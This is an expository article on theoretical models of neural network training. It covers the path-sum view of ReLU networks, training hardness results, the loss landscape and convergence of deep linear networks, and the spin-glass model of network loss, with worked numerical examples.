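# Random-variable and linear-unit models of neural networks: what they prove and what they leave out

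## Why trained networks resist proof, and what can be replaced

A neural network is a mathematical function that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Training works very well in practice, but nobody has a general proof of why. Many existing theorems concern an altered network, in which random variables replace some parts or every unit is linear. Such models go back to the 1980s, and theorists still use them because they are among the few settings in which anyone can calculate what a deep network will do.

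Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, because the parts interact nonlinearly and in very many dimensions. A network with six weights is enough to show the problem, but some terms need defining first.

### Units, weights and the training loss

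Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the results (usually with a constant, the bias) and applies an activation function to the total. The standard activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $\max(0,x)$, so a positive total passes unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Units between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden units. $L$ is the number of weight layers, so a network with one hidden layer has $L=2$. The formulas omit biases because they aren't essential to the argument.

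The training loss measures how badly the network fits its examples. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, use the squared error, as most of this literature does. With the customary factor of one half, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(W)=\tfrac12\sum_i \|f_W(x_i)-y_i\|^2,$$

where $W$ is the full set of weights, $f_W(x_i)$ the network's output on example $i$, and $y_i$ the target. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats the update $W \leftarrow W-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(W)$: it computes the slope of the loss in every weight and takes a small step downhill, of a size set by the learning rate $\eta$.

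At a critical point, the gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent stops. The point may be a local minimum, where no nearby setting of the weights has a lower loss. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than the lowest achievable loss. A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, helps distinguish types of critical points. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along perpendicular directions, and the index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues. (Some papers, including *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin et al., 2014), use the fraction of negative eigenvalues instead.) The function $x^2-y^2$ has a saddle at the origin with eigenvalues $2$ and $-2$, so its index is 1, and the negative eigenvalue corresponds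 to the $y$ direction, along which the function decreases. The function $x^2-y^4$ also decreases along $y$ away from the origin, but its eigenvalues there are $2$ and $0$. This is a bad saddle, where the function decreases in a direction that second derivatives do not reveal.

### The output as a sum over paths

A ReLU is a multiplication by a switch. Write $z$ for a unit's weighted input; then $\max(0,z)=g\cdot z$, where the gate $g$ is 1 if $z>0$ and 0 otherwise. Substitute this at every hidden unit, multiply out the brackets, and the output becomes a sum with one term for each path from an input to the output:

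$$f_W(x)=\sum_{p} x_{p}\,A_p(x,W)\prod_{k=1}^{L}w_p^{(k)}.$$

Here $x_p$ is the input at which path $p$ starts, $w_p^{(k)}$ is the weight it uses in layer $k$, and $A_p$ is the product of the gates along it, so $A_p=1$ only if every gate is open. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, give the formula in this form, with no activation function at the output. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, had earlier used a version that also applies a ReLU to the output unit and multiplies everything by a normalising constant. In that paper, the depth $H$ equals $L$. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, counts hidden layers, so his $H$ is $L-1$.

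A small example network has two inputs $x_1,x_2$, two hidden units $h_1,h_2$ and one output $y$. Unit $h_1$ receives $2x_1-x_2$, unit $h_2$ receives $-x_1+3x_2$, and the output is $y=3h_1+2h_2$. On the input $(1,1)$ the hidden units receive 1 and 2, both gates are open, and the output is $3\cdot1+2\cdot2=7$. On the input $(1,3)$ unit $h_1$ receives $-1$ and its gate closes. In the last column of the table, the input is $(1,1)$ again, but only the weight from $x_1$ to $h_1$ is changed, from 2 to 0.5, so $h_1$ receives $-0.5$.

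| Path | Product of weights | Input (1,1) | Input (1,3) | Input (1,1), weight lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1\to h_1\to y$ | $2\cdot3=6$ | 6 | closed | closed |
| $x_2\to h_1\to y$ | $-1\cdot3=-3$ | −3 | closed | closed |
| $x_1\to h_2\to y$ | $-1\cdot2=-2$ | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| $x_2\to h_2\to y$ | $3\cdot2=6$ | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Output | | 7 | 16 | 4 |

In the second row of the last column, the path from $x_2$ through $h_1$ has closed, although neither of its weights has changed. It closed because it shares a gate with a path whose weight did change.

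### Why the gates defeat analysis

If the gates were fixed, the formula would be linear in the input and a polynomial of degree $L$ in the weights. But the gates change, and Choromanska and colleagues describe the result as a continuous piecewise polynomial whose terms switch in and out at the boundaries between pieces. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) describes the geometry of the pieces for a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit divides the input space along a flat boundary (in the example, the line $x_2=2x_1$ for $h_1$), and between boundaries the network is a linear function plus a constant. Training moves the boundaries but not the data points, and a unit's gate flips for a data point whenever the unit's boundary crosses it.

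The effect on the loss appears even when we train only one weight, the weight $a$ from $x_1$ to $h_1$, and freeze the other five. With the single training input $(1,1)$ and target 7, the output is $4+3\max(0,a-1)$. For $a>1$ the loss is $4.5(a-2)^2$, a parabola with its minimum of zero at $a=2$. For $a<1$ the gate is shut and the loss is flat at 4.5. Gradient descent from $a=0.5$ never moves because the gradient is zero, so every $a$ below 1 is a spurious local minimum of this one-weight problem. If the other weights are also trained, the paths through $h_2$ can make up the difference, so the example proves nothing about the full network. It does show that the slope at a point gives no information about the loss beyond the next switch.

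The gates seem to keep changing in important ways after early training, so an analysis can't safely treat them as fixed from that point. Lakshminarayanan and Singh froze the gates and trained only the weights on the paths, using the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks with gates from early in training did poorly on new images, while those with gates from late in training did as well as an ordinary ReLU network. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost everything such a network learns is stored in its gates, so a model without gates would leave out most of what the network learns.

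The other obstacle is that paths share weights. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 11,100 weights and 100,000 paths, so the path products cannot vary freely. The disproportion is much larger in real networks. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) puts the number of paths in ResNet18, a modest image classifier, at around $10^{53}$. The usual tools for large sums, such as the central limit theorem, require terms that are independent or nearly so, but here a great many paths start from the same input and use the same weights and gates.

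ReLU networks can also compute the same function with different weights. Doubling the weights into $h_1$ and halving the weight out of it, for example, changes none of the path products in the table, so the output stays the same on every input. A minimum with nonzero weights therefore lies on a curve of equally good settings, along which the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. But Lebeurrier and colleagues note that gradient descent generally takes two rescaled copies of one network along different trajectories, and that an extreme rescaling can make training arbitrarily bad.

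### Hardness, and why local minima became the target

Training is also hard in the complexity-theory sense. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, which Blum and Rivest presented in 1988 and published in a journal in 1992, considers a network with $n$ binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. The hidden and output units are threshold units, which output one of two values depending on whether their weighted input exceeds a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any choice of weights classifies every example in a given labelled list correctly is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

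The proof encodes another NP-complete problem, set splitting, as a training set. Set splitting asks whether a collection of elements can be divided into two groups so that no listed subset falls entirely in one group. Each element becomes a negative example with a single 1 in its own position, and each listed subset becomes a positive example with 1s at all its members. The origin is also a positive example. The two hidden units act as two planes through this space. If all the positive points must lie in one corner formed by the planes, each negative point lies beyond at least one plane, which sorts the elements into two groups. A single plane that cut off every member of a listed subset would also cut off their sum, which is the subset's positive example. So planes that classify every example correctly give a valid split, and vice versa. Six extra examples rule out the other ways the output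 unit could combine its two inputs.

This theorem does not quite apply to ReLU networks, though people often cite it for them. Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, wrote that they could not see how to get ReLU hardness from it, and they proved separately that minimising the squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. Froese and Hertrich showed that with one hidden layer the problem stays NP-hard when the data have only two input dimensions. Storing weights at finite precision does not remove the hardness. For this case, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, proved that training deep ReLU networks is NP-complete, while computing the exact gradient for one step of descent takes only polynomial time.

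All of these are worst-case results. They guarantee that some hard training sets exist, but the ones people use in practice, such as collections of photographs, may not be among them. Kawaguchi writes that such worries nonetheless helped shrink the field, as researchers moved to methods with convex losses, for which every local minimum is global. Then large networks started to work. Choromanska and colleagues report that experimenters who trained them repeatedly got very similar performance each time, as though the many local minima were all about equally good. Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points, not local minima, were the real obstacle in high dimensions.

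That suggested trying to prove that the loss has no poor local minima. If they are scattered everywhere, guaranteeing success means searching a volume that grows exponentially with the number of weights. Without them, the only obstacles are saddle points, which have a direction of escape wherever the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. A non-convex loss without spurious local minima would therefore be almost as easy to optimize as a convex one.

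But the hardness results limit how general such a theorem can be. If all local minima were global for every training set and every small ReLU network, and descent always reached one in polynomial time, then descent would efficiently solve an NP-hard problem, which almost nobody believes possible. So a theorem strong enough to explain easy training has to restrict the data, make the network very wide, or change the network in some other way. Froese and Hertrich note that a network with at least as many hidden units as examples can fit them all exactly, provided identical inputs carry identical labels, but descent may not find that fit.

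### Four substitutions

| Substitution | What it replaces | What becomes independent or linear |
|---|---|---|
| Linear units | Every gate is fixed open | The output is linear in the input |
| Random gates | A coin flip decides whether a path is open | Gates are independent of the inputs and the weights |
| Fresh random weights | New random draws replace the trained or reused weights | Weights are independent of the signals they multiply |
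| Linear part plus noise | A linear term and Gaussian noise replace a unit's nonlinear output | The unit is linear in its input, and the noise is independent of it |

With linear units, the example becomes a deep linear network. Its output on $(1,3)$ is 13 instead of 16, because the two paths through $h_1$ stay active and contribute $6-9=-3$. The output still depends on products of weights, so the loss is still non-convex.

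Random gates still open and close paths, but no longer in response to the input or the weights. Every path has the same probability of being open, and the two paths through $h_1$ need not open and close together, although they must in the real network. Choromanska and colleagues needed random gates and several other assumptions, including independent inputs for every path, to turn the loss into a spin-glass model from the physics of disordered magnets. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) still lists the independence assumption as unverified for practical architectures.

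Modeling a network's weights as fresh random draws is accurate before the first step of training, when the weights are random and independent of the data. Training then makes them depend on the data. Computing a gradient sends the network's error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards, but the calculation usually also treats the backward weights as a new random copy.

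Replacing a unit with a linear part plus noise is the least drastic of the four replacements, because it keeps some of the nonlinearity's effect. The noise has the same size as the part of the unit's output that the linear term misses. In the real network, that remainder is a deterministic function of the unit's input, so treating it as independent noise requires a large network and conditions on both the weights and the data.

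## Removing the activation function: the loss surface of deep linear networks

Fixing every gate open leaves a network that only multiplies by matrices. Write $W_k$ for the matrix of weights in layer $k$, with $d_{k-1}$ columns and $d_k$ rows, so that $d_0$ is the number of inputs and $d_L$ the number of outputs. The deep linear network computes

$$f_W(x)=W_LW_{L-1}\cdots W_1x=Ax .$$

A product of matrices is a matrix, so the extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute. The six-weight example becomes $y=4x_1+3x_2$, which needs no hidden units. Extra layers can even limit what the network can compute, because the rank of $A$ cannot exceed the width of the narrowest layer.

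The layers do change the training problem. With the training inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the targets as the columns of $Y$, the squared error is

$$\mathcal{L}(W)=\tfrac12\|W_L\cdots W_1X-Y\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. As a function of $A$ alone this is ordinary least squares, which is convex and has the solution $A_\star=YX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}$ whenever $XX^\top$ is invertible. As a function of the separate matrices it is not convex. The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers and a single training example with input 1 and target 1, so the loss is $\tfrac12(w_2w_1-1)^2$. This is zero at $(1,1)$ and at $(-1,-1)$ but $\tfrac12$ at the origin, halfway between them, and a convex function cannot rise between two of its minima.

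Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, use this case to build intuition. The global minima form the hyperbola $w_2w_1=1$, and the only other critical point is the origin, where the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues $1$ and $-1$. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to the direction $w_1=w_2$. Along $w_1=w_2=t$, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-t^2)^2$, which decreases as $t$ moves away from zero. The origin is therefore a saddle, and the second derivatives are enough to find a direction in which the loss decreases.

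### The theorem for one hidden layer, and for any number

In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved, in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, that larger matrices bring nothing worse when $L=2$. In Kawaguchi's restatement, the network has equally many inputs and outputs and a narrower hidden layer, $XX^\top$ and $XY^\top$ are invertible, and the matrix

$$\Sigma=YX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}XY^\top$$

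has distinct eigenvalues. Then every local minimum is global, and the loss is convex in either weight matrix while the other stays fixed. Baldi and Hornik conjectured that both statements also hold for deeper networks. Baldi and Zhiqin Lu proved the convexity part in 2012, but the part about local minima stayed open until 2016.

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how the least-squares predictions $A_\star X$ vary, and its eigenvectors determine where the critical points are. For an autoencoder, whose targets are its own inputs, $\Sigma$ is $XX^\top$ and the eigenvectors are the principal components of the data. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) gives the general statement for any $L$. At every critical point, the product $A$ is the least-squares solution projected onto the span of some subset of the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and the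 loss is $\tfrac12\|Y\|_F^2$ minus half the sum of the corresponding eigenvalues.

Take two training inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with targets $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Then $A_\star=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$, and there are four possible products:

| Eigenvectors kept | Product $A$ | Loss | Hidden width 1 | Hidden width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | 5 | Saddle | Saddle |
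| Second | $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ | 4.5 | Saddle | Saddle |
| First | $\mathrm{diag}(3,0)$ | 0.5 | Global minimum | Saddle |
| Both | $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ | 0 | Out of reach | Global minimum |

In the second row, the network's only hidden unit has learned the weaker direction, but it can rotate to the stronger one without unlearning the weaker one first. Set $W_2=(\sin\theta,\cos\theta)^\top$ and $W_1=(3\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$. The loss is then $4.5-4\sin^2\theta$, which falls continuously from 4.5 to 0.5 as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, so the second row is not a spurious minimum. Lejay and colleagues use rotations of this kind in their general proof.

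The number of such products grows quickly. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, labels each product with a string of zeros and ones, one digit per eigenvector. With ten outputs, distinct eigenvalues and wide enough layers, there are 1,024 products, one of which is the global minimum.

Kawaguchi's theorem covers every depth and every choice of widths. It assumes that $XX^\top$ and $XY^\top$ have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that $\Sigma$ has distinct eigenvalues. Under those conditions:

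- every local minimum is a global minimum;
- every other critical point is a saddle;
- for $L=2$ the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle, while for $L\geq3$ bad saddles exist.

The conditions on the data are mild, but real data can violate them. $XX^\top$ has full rank only if there are at least as many examples as inputs and no input is a linear combination of the others, so a pixel that is black in every photograph violates this condition. Full rank of $XY^\top$ means that no combination of the outputs is uncorrelated with all the inputs. The eigenvalue condition requires the eigenvalues to be distinct. Given enough examples, randomly drawn data satisfy all three conditions almost surely. Later proofs need weaker assumptions; for the squared error, Lejay and colleagues assume only that $XX^\top$ has full rank. They also show that a continuous path of decreasing loss leads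 from every critical point that is not a global minimum to a global minimum.

### Why the proof goes through

Let $G=(AX-Y)X^\top$ be the gradient of the least-squares loss with respect to the product $A$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to layer $k$ is

$$\nabla_{W_k}\mathcal{L}=(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^\top\,G\,(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

If $G=0$, then $A$ solves the least-squares problem and the point is a global minimum. At any other critical point, $G$ is nonzero, but multiplying it by the surrounding matrices gives zero in all $L$ of these equations. This can happen only if those matrices have lost rank or a narrow layer prevents them from having full rank.

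Kawaguchi first treats the points where the product of the middle matrices, $W_{L-1}\cdots W_2$, has the highest rank that the hidden widths allow. A critical point of this kind is a global minimum if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. When $L=2$ there are no middle matrices, so the rank condition always holds and the proof is complete.

For deeper networks, first and second derivatives aren't always enough to tell a saddle from a minimum. Adding one layer to the scalar example makes the loss $\tfrac12(w_3w_2w_1-1)^2$. Every first derivative has a product of two weights as a factor, and every term of every second derivative contains at least one weight, so the gradient and the Hessian are both zero at the origin. These derivatives therefore can't rule out a minimum there. But along $w_1=w_2=w_3=t$ the loss is $\tfrac12(1-t^3)^2$, which is lower than at the origin for small positive $t$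 and higher for small negative $t$, so the origin is a bad saddle.

The proof instead relies on the definition of a local minimum. If a point is a local minimum, any sufficiently close point with the same loss is one too, so the gradient there must also be zero. Suppose the origin of the three-weight example were a local minimum. Changing $w_2$ and $w_3$ to a small nonzero $\varepsilon$ while leaving $w_1$ at zero keeps the product at zero and the loss at $\tfrac12$, so the new point would also be a local minimum. But the derivative with respect to $w_1$ there is $-\varepsilon^2 \neq 0$, so the origin is not a local minimum.

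Kawaguchi does the same with matrices. When the product has lost rank, he changes one layer after another by arbitrarily small amounts, restoring the rank without changing the loss, until he reaches a point that the Hessian argument covers.

### Other loss functions and the width condition

Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, showed that this perturbation trick can carry the entire proof, with no Hessian. Their theorem holds for any convex differentiable loss, which includes the cross-entropy loss common in classification, and it makes no assumptions about the data. In exchange it restricts the architecture: every hidden layer must be at least as wide as the input layer or the output layer, whichever is narrower,

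$$d_k\geq\min(d_0,d_L)\quad\text{for every hidden layer }k .$$

A classifier with ten classes therefore needs at least ten units in each hidden layer, if it has ten or more inputs.

The proof starts with the case where the lower layers map some input direction to zero. Some weights in the layers above then receive no signal, so they can change without affecting $A$, the product of all the weight matrices. Comparing the gradient equations before and after such changes, one layer at a time, shows that the gradient with respect to $A$ is zero at any such local minimum. Since the loss is convex in $A$, the local minimum is global.

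A deep linear network can have a spurious local minimum if the loss is convex in $A$ but not differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht give an example with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, so that $A=(a_1,a_2)$. The loss is $|a_1|+\max(1-a_2,0)-1$, whose lowest value is $-1$. At $W_1=0$, $W_2=(1,0)$ the loss is 0. After any small enough change to the weights, $|a_2|\leq\tfrac12|a_1|$ and the loss is $|a_1|-a_2\geq0$, so this point is a local minimum but not a global one.

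Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, independently proved a stronger theorem under the same width condition. Let $\ell_0(A)$ be any differentiable loss, convex or not. At a critical point of the network's loss, if $\nabla\ell_0(A)\neq0$, the point is a saddle. If $\nabla\ell_0(A)=0$, the point is a global minimum exactly when $A$ is a global minimum of $\ell_0$. Their corollary adds the assumption that every critical point of $\ell_0$ is a global minimum, as it is for the squared error. Then the network has only global minima and saddles, and telling them apart takes one matrix product and one gradient. (The rest of the paper is about networks with real activation functions, where spurious minima return.)

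The table shows one case where this test works and one where it fails because the width condition doesn't hold. At $A=\mathrm{diag}(3,0)$, the gradient of the squared error is $\mathrm{diag}(0,-1)$ in both cases. With two hidden units the point is a saddle, as the test indicates, but with one hidden unit it is a global minimum.

Every local minimum of the squared error is global under suitable restrictions on either the data or the layer widths, with no restriction on the other. Achour and colleagues cite a proof that poor local minima can exist when neither is restricted.

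### Where the bad saddles are

Kawaguchi proved that bad saddles exist for $L\geq3$ by setting every matrix except the last to zero and letting the last one vary. With $L=3$, this family includes points that are not bad saddles. In the scalar example, the point $w_1=w_2=0$ with $w_3\neq0$ is critical, but its Hessian has eigenvalues $w_3$, $-w_3$ and $0$, so it is an ordinary saddle. The theorem still holds because the all-zero point is a bad saddle for every $L\geq3$.

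Achour and colleagues later found all the bad saddles, under the same data conditions as Kawaguchi. At a bad saddle, the product of the weight matrices has a rank $r$ below the width of the narrowest layer and is the best possible fit of that rank. In the table, with at least three layers of width 2, bad saddles can occur at the losses 5 and 0.5 but never at 4.5, because $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ is not the best fit of rank 1. The weight matrices must also meet a condition on the ranks of their partial products, which holds if three of the matrices have rank $r$. Both kinds of saddle occur at the losses 5 and 0.5, though Achour and colleagues expect the bad ones to be much rarer.

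To test whether the distinction matters in practice, they also trained linear networks with $L=5$ on random data using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. They started each run at a distance from a saddle of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam escaped quickly from saddles with a negative eigenvalue. Near bad saddles, the loss usually stayed on a plateau for many epochs (passes through the training data), which someone watching only the loss could easily mistake for the end of training.

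*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) shows that regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights, can leave only local minima and saddles with a negative Hessian eigenvalue, but those local minima need not be global. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2)$ to the three-weight loss makes every Hessian eigenvalue at the origin equal to $\lambda$, so the bad saddle becomes a local minimum with loss $\tfrac12$. For $\lambda<\tfrac13$ this minimum is not global, because the point $(1,1,1)$ has the lower loss $\tfrac32\lambda$.

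### From a good landscape to a guarantee of arrival

A landscape theorem classifies the points where the gradient is zero. It doesn't establish that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, or how long that takes. Even in the two-weight example, gradient descent fails from some starting points. From $w_1=1$, $w_2=-1$, gradient descent with a small learning rate keeps the two weights exactly opposite and shrinks both towards zero, so it converges to the saddle. Almost any small change to that starting point would let it escape.

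Known theorems for general problems guarantee convergence if the loss has no poor local minima and the Hessian at every saddle has a negative eigenvalue. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Arora, Golowich and colleagues, 2018) points out that these theorems don't apply when $L\geq3$, because the Hessian at some saddles has no negative eigenvalue. The paper instead analyzes the path that gradient descent takes.

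Their theorem assumes the squared error and whitened inputs, meaning inputs that someone has transformed so that $\tfrac1mXX^\top$ is the identity for $m$ examples. Up to a constant, the average loss is then $\tfrac12\|A-\Phi\|_F^2$, where $\Phi=\tfrac1mYX^\top$ is the target matrix. There are two conditions on the starting weights:

- **Approximate balance.** Neighbouring layers have nearly matching sizes: $\|W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}-W_kW_k^\top\|_F\leq\delta$ for every $k<L$, with $\delta=c^2/(256L^3\|\Phi\|_F^{2(L-1)/L})$.
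- **Deficiency margin.** The initial product is already fairly close to the target: $\|A-\Phi\|_F\leq\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)-c$ for some $c>0$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value.

The margin can hold only if $\Phi$ has full rank and the hidden layers meet the width condition above. If the learning rate also satisfies

$$\eta\leq\frac{c^{(4L-2)/L}}{6144\,L^3\,\|\Phi\|_F^{(6L-4)/L}},$$

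then the loss above its minimum is at most $\epsilon$ after

$$T\geq\frac{1}{\eta\,c^{2(L-1)/L}}\,\ln\frac{\ell(0)}{\epsilon}$$

steps, where $\ell(0)$ is its initial value.

The margin keeps the initial loss below that of any matrix without full rank, because every such matrix lies at least $\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)$ away from the target. Descent only lowers the loss, so the product keeps full rank throughout. Balance then ensures that the gradient can't become small until the loss does. In the table's example $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, so training has to start with a loss below 0.5. This starting loss is lower than the loss at every saddle, so the theorem gives no information about how descent gets past one.

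The constants are also very pessimistic. In the three-weight example, when all weights are equal and their product is 0.5, we have $c=0.5$. The theorem then allows a learning rate of about $6\times10^{-7}$ and guarantees a loss of $10^{-5}$ after roughly 40 million steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent reaches the same loss in fewer than 20 steps.

With a single output and small random initial weights, the margin condition holds with probability close to one half, since the initial product of the layers is about as likely to point towards the target as away from it. For this case, Arora and colleagues prove convergence with constant probability, using an initialisation that draws the whole product at random and then divides it evenly among the layers. They leave open whether the result holds for the usual method of drawing each layer independently.

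Narrow networks are a known obstacle to a general result for gradient descent. Ohad Shamir proved in 2018 that in linear networks of width 1, gradient descent from standard random starts can need a number of steps exponential in the depth. The gradient for one weight contains the product of all the others, and with 20 layers and every weight at 0.5, that product is about two millionths. Achour and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent converges in polynomial time from a standard Gaussian start if the linear network is wide enough.

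Arora and colleagues saw the effect of depth when they trained linear networks to predict ethanol concentrations from 128 gas-sensor features. When the layers were initialized independently, a network with $L=3$ converged within a few hundred steps for a range of initial weight sizes. With $L=8$ the range that worked was narrow, and outside it training often failed to converge within a million steps. Balanced initialization made both networks converge quickly at almost every size tried. It also improved the training of a small ReLU network on MNIST, which the theorem does not cover.

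Even for these linear networks, the theory of convergence is much less complete than the theory of the loss landscape. Lejay and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that rigorous guarantees for gradient methods still held only in idealised regimes or under restrictive assumptions.

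## Replacing each gate with a coin flip: the spin-glass model

A deep linear network keeps every path open. In 2015 Choromanska and colleagues changed the ReLU network less drastically, letting paths still open and close, but at random. With several further assumptions, the network's loss becomes the energy of a spherical spin glass, a random function whose critical points mathematicians had already counted.

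Spin glasses are disordered magnetic alloys that physicists began to study in the early 1970s. Each atom in a magnet has a spin, which acts like a small magnet. In iron, neighbouring spins tend to align. In a spin glass, some groups of spins have less energy when they align and others when they don't, and usually no arrangement gives every group its lowest energy. Subag (2026), in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses*, traces the standard models to 1975, when theorists began representing the disorder with random interaction strengths. In the spherical version, the spins are real numbers with a fixed sum of squares. Physicists call the function that gives the energy of each arrangement the Hamiltonian.

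### From the path sum to a random polynomial

The derivation starts from the path sum for a two-way classifier with one output and $\Psi$ paths. The output $Y$ is that sum multiplied by $q=\Psi^{-(L-1)/(2L)}$, which only sets the scale.

Choromanska and colleagues model $A_p$, the product of the gates on a path, as a Bernoulli variable, a coin flip that gives 1 with probability $\rho$ and 0 otherwise. Every path has the same $\rho$, and the flips are independent of the inputs. Averaging over the flips replaces each $A_p$ with $\rho$:

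$$\mathbb{E}_A[Y]=q\rho\sum_{p=1}^{\Psi}x_p\prod_{k=1}^{L}w_p^{(k)}.$$

From here on, the gates contribute only a constant factor.

The next assumption gives each path its own input, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In a real network, all paths that start at the same input carry the same number. In the earlier example with 100,000 paths, the model replaces 10 input values with 100,000 independent ones. This makes the averaged output Gaussian for any fixed weights, because it is a sum of independent Gaussian terms. Choromanska and colleagues call this the fully decoupled model. They justify it partly by pointing out that nobody had a theory of how neural networks optimise, with or without the independence assumption.

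The sum still has a layered structure, because each path takes one weight from every layer, whereas a spin glass has a single pool of variables that combine in every possible order. To merge the layers into one pool, Choromanska and colleagues assume that the weights are redundant, meaning that a network with the same connections but only $s$ distinct weight values, each reused in many places, classifies almost every input the same way. They prove that if two such networks disagree on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, the signs of their outputs have a correlation of at least $(1-2\epsilon)/(1+2\epsilon)$, which is about 0.90 for $\epsilon=0.025$. As evidence of redundancy, they cite work in which up to 95% of a network's parameters were redundant. They also trained a network on part of MNIST while allowing only three weight values, and its accuracy fell by less than 2.5%. Similar accuracy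 is a weaker condition than the agreement that the theorem assumes, since two equally accurate networks can misclassify different images.

The uniformity assumption spreads the distinct weights evenly over the connections. There are $s^L$ ordered lists of $L$ weights, so each list should occur on about $\Psi/s^L$ of the paths. If the real numbers stay within a factor $c$ of this, the output has a correlation of at least $1/c^2$ with the output of a perfectly even network. (A factor of 2 therefore guarantees only 0.25.) Choosing $s=\Lambda=\Psi^{1/L}$ makes every list occur exactly once, and the averaged output becomes

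$$\hat Y=q\rho\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_L=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\dots i_L}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_L}.$$

The number $\Lambda$ can be far smaller than the number of weights. For the network with 100,000 paths and 11,100 weights, $\Lambda$ is about 46.

Turning this output into a loss requires another assumption. Choromanska and colleagues treat two losses, the absolute error $|Y_t-Y|$ and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-Y_tY)$, where $Y_t$ is the correct label. For the absolute error, they set the labels to $\pm S$, where $S$ is the largest value $\hat Y$ can take, so the loss is $S-\hat Y$ or $S+\hat Y$. For the hinge loss, they replace the maximum with one more coin flip, independent of the output. Either loss is then a constant plus or minus a multiple of $\hat Y$. Flipping the signs of all the $X$ variables leaves their distribution unchanged, so the plus and minus versions have the same distribution and the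 model no longer depends on the label. The squared error doesn't fit this derivation because it is not linear in the output.

The last assumption fixes the sum of the squared weights, which puts them on a sphere. After rescaling the weights and dropping constants, the loss is

$$\mathcal{H}(w)=\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(L-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_L=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\dots i_L}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_L},\qquad \frac1\Lambda\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda}w_i^2=1 .$$

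This is the Hamiltonian of the $L$-spin spherical spin glass. The weights take the place of the spins, and the path inputs are the random interaction strengths.

The six-weight example has four paths and $L=2$, so $\Lambda=2$ and the loss becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(X_{11}w_1^2+(X_{12}+X_{21})\,w_1w_2+X_{22}w_2^2\right)$$

on the circle $w_1^2+w_2^2=2$. Six weights have become two. The term in $w_1^2$ corresponds to a path with the same weight in both layers, although the original network has no such path.

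Choromanska and colleagues call some of their assumptions possibly unrealistic, and three of the researchers soon posed removing those assumptions as an open problem. Baskerville's *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) extended the model to general activation functions and to generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of networks trained against each other.

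### Counting the critical points

At any given point on the sphere, the energy is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance $\Lambda$. The lowest energies are much further from zero than this suggests, because there are so many points. They are proportional to $\Lambda$, so we write the energy as $\Lambda u$. *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý, 2010) calculates the expected number of critical points at each $u$ using the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of points with zero gradient in terms of the determinant of the Hessian at those points. The calculation is feasible for a spin glass because the Hessian at a critical point of known energy is a random symmetric Gaussian matrix plus a multiple of the identity.

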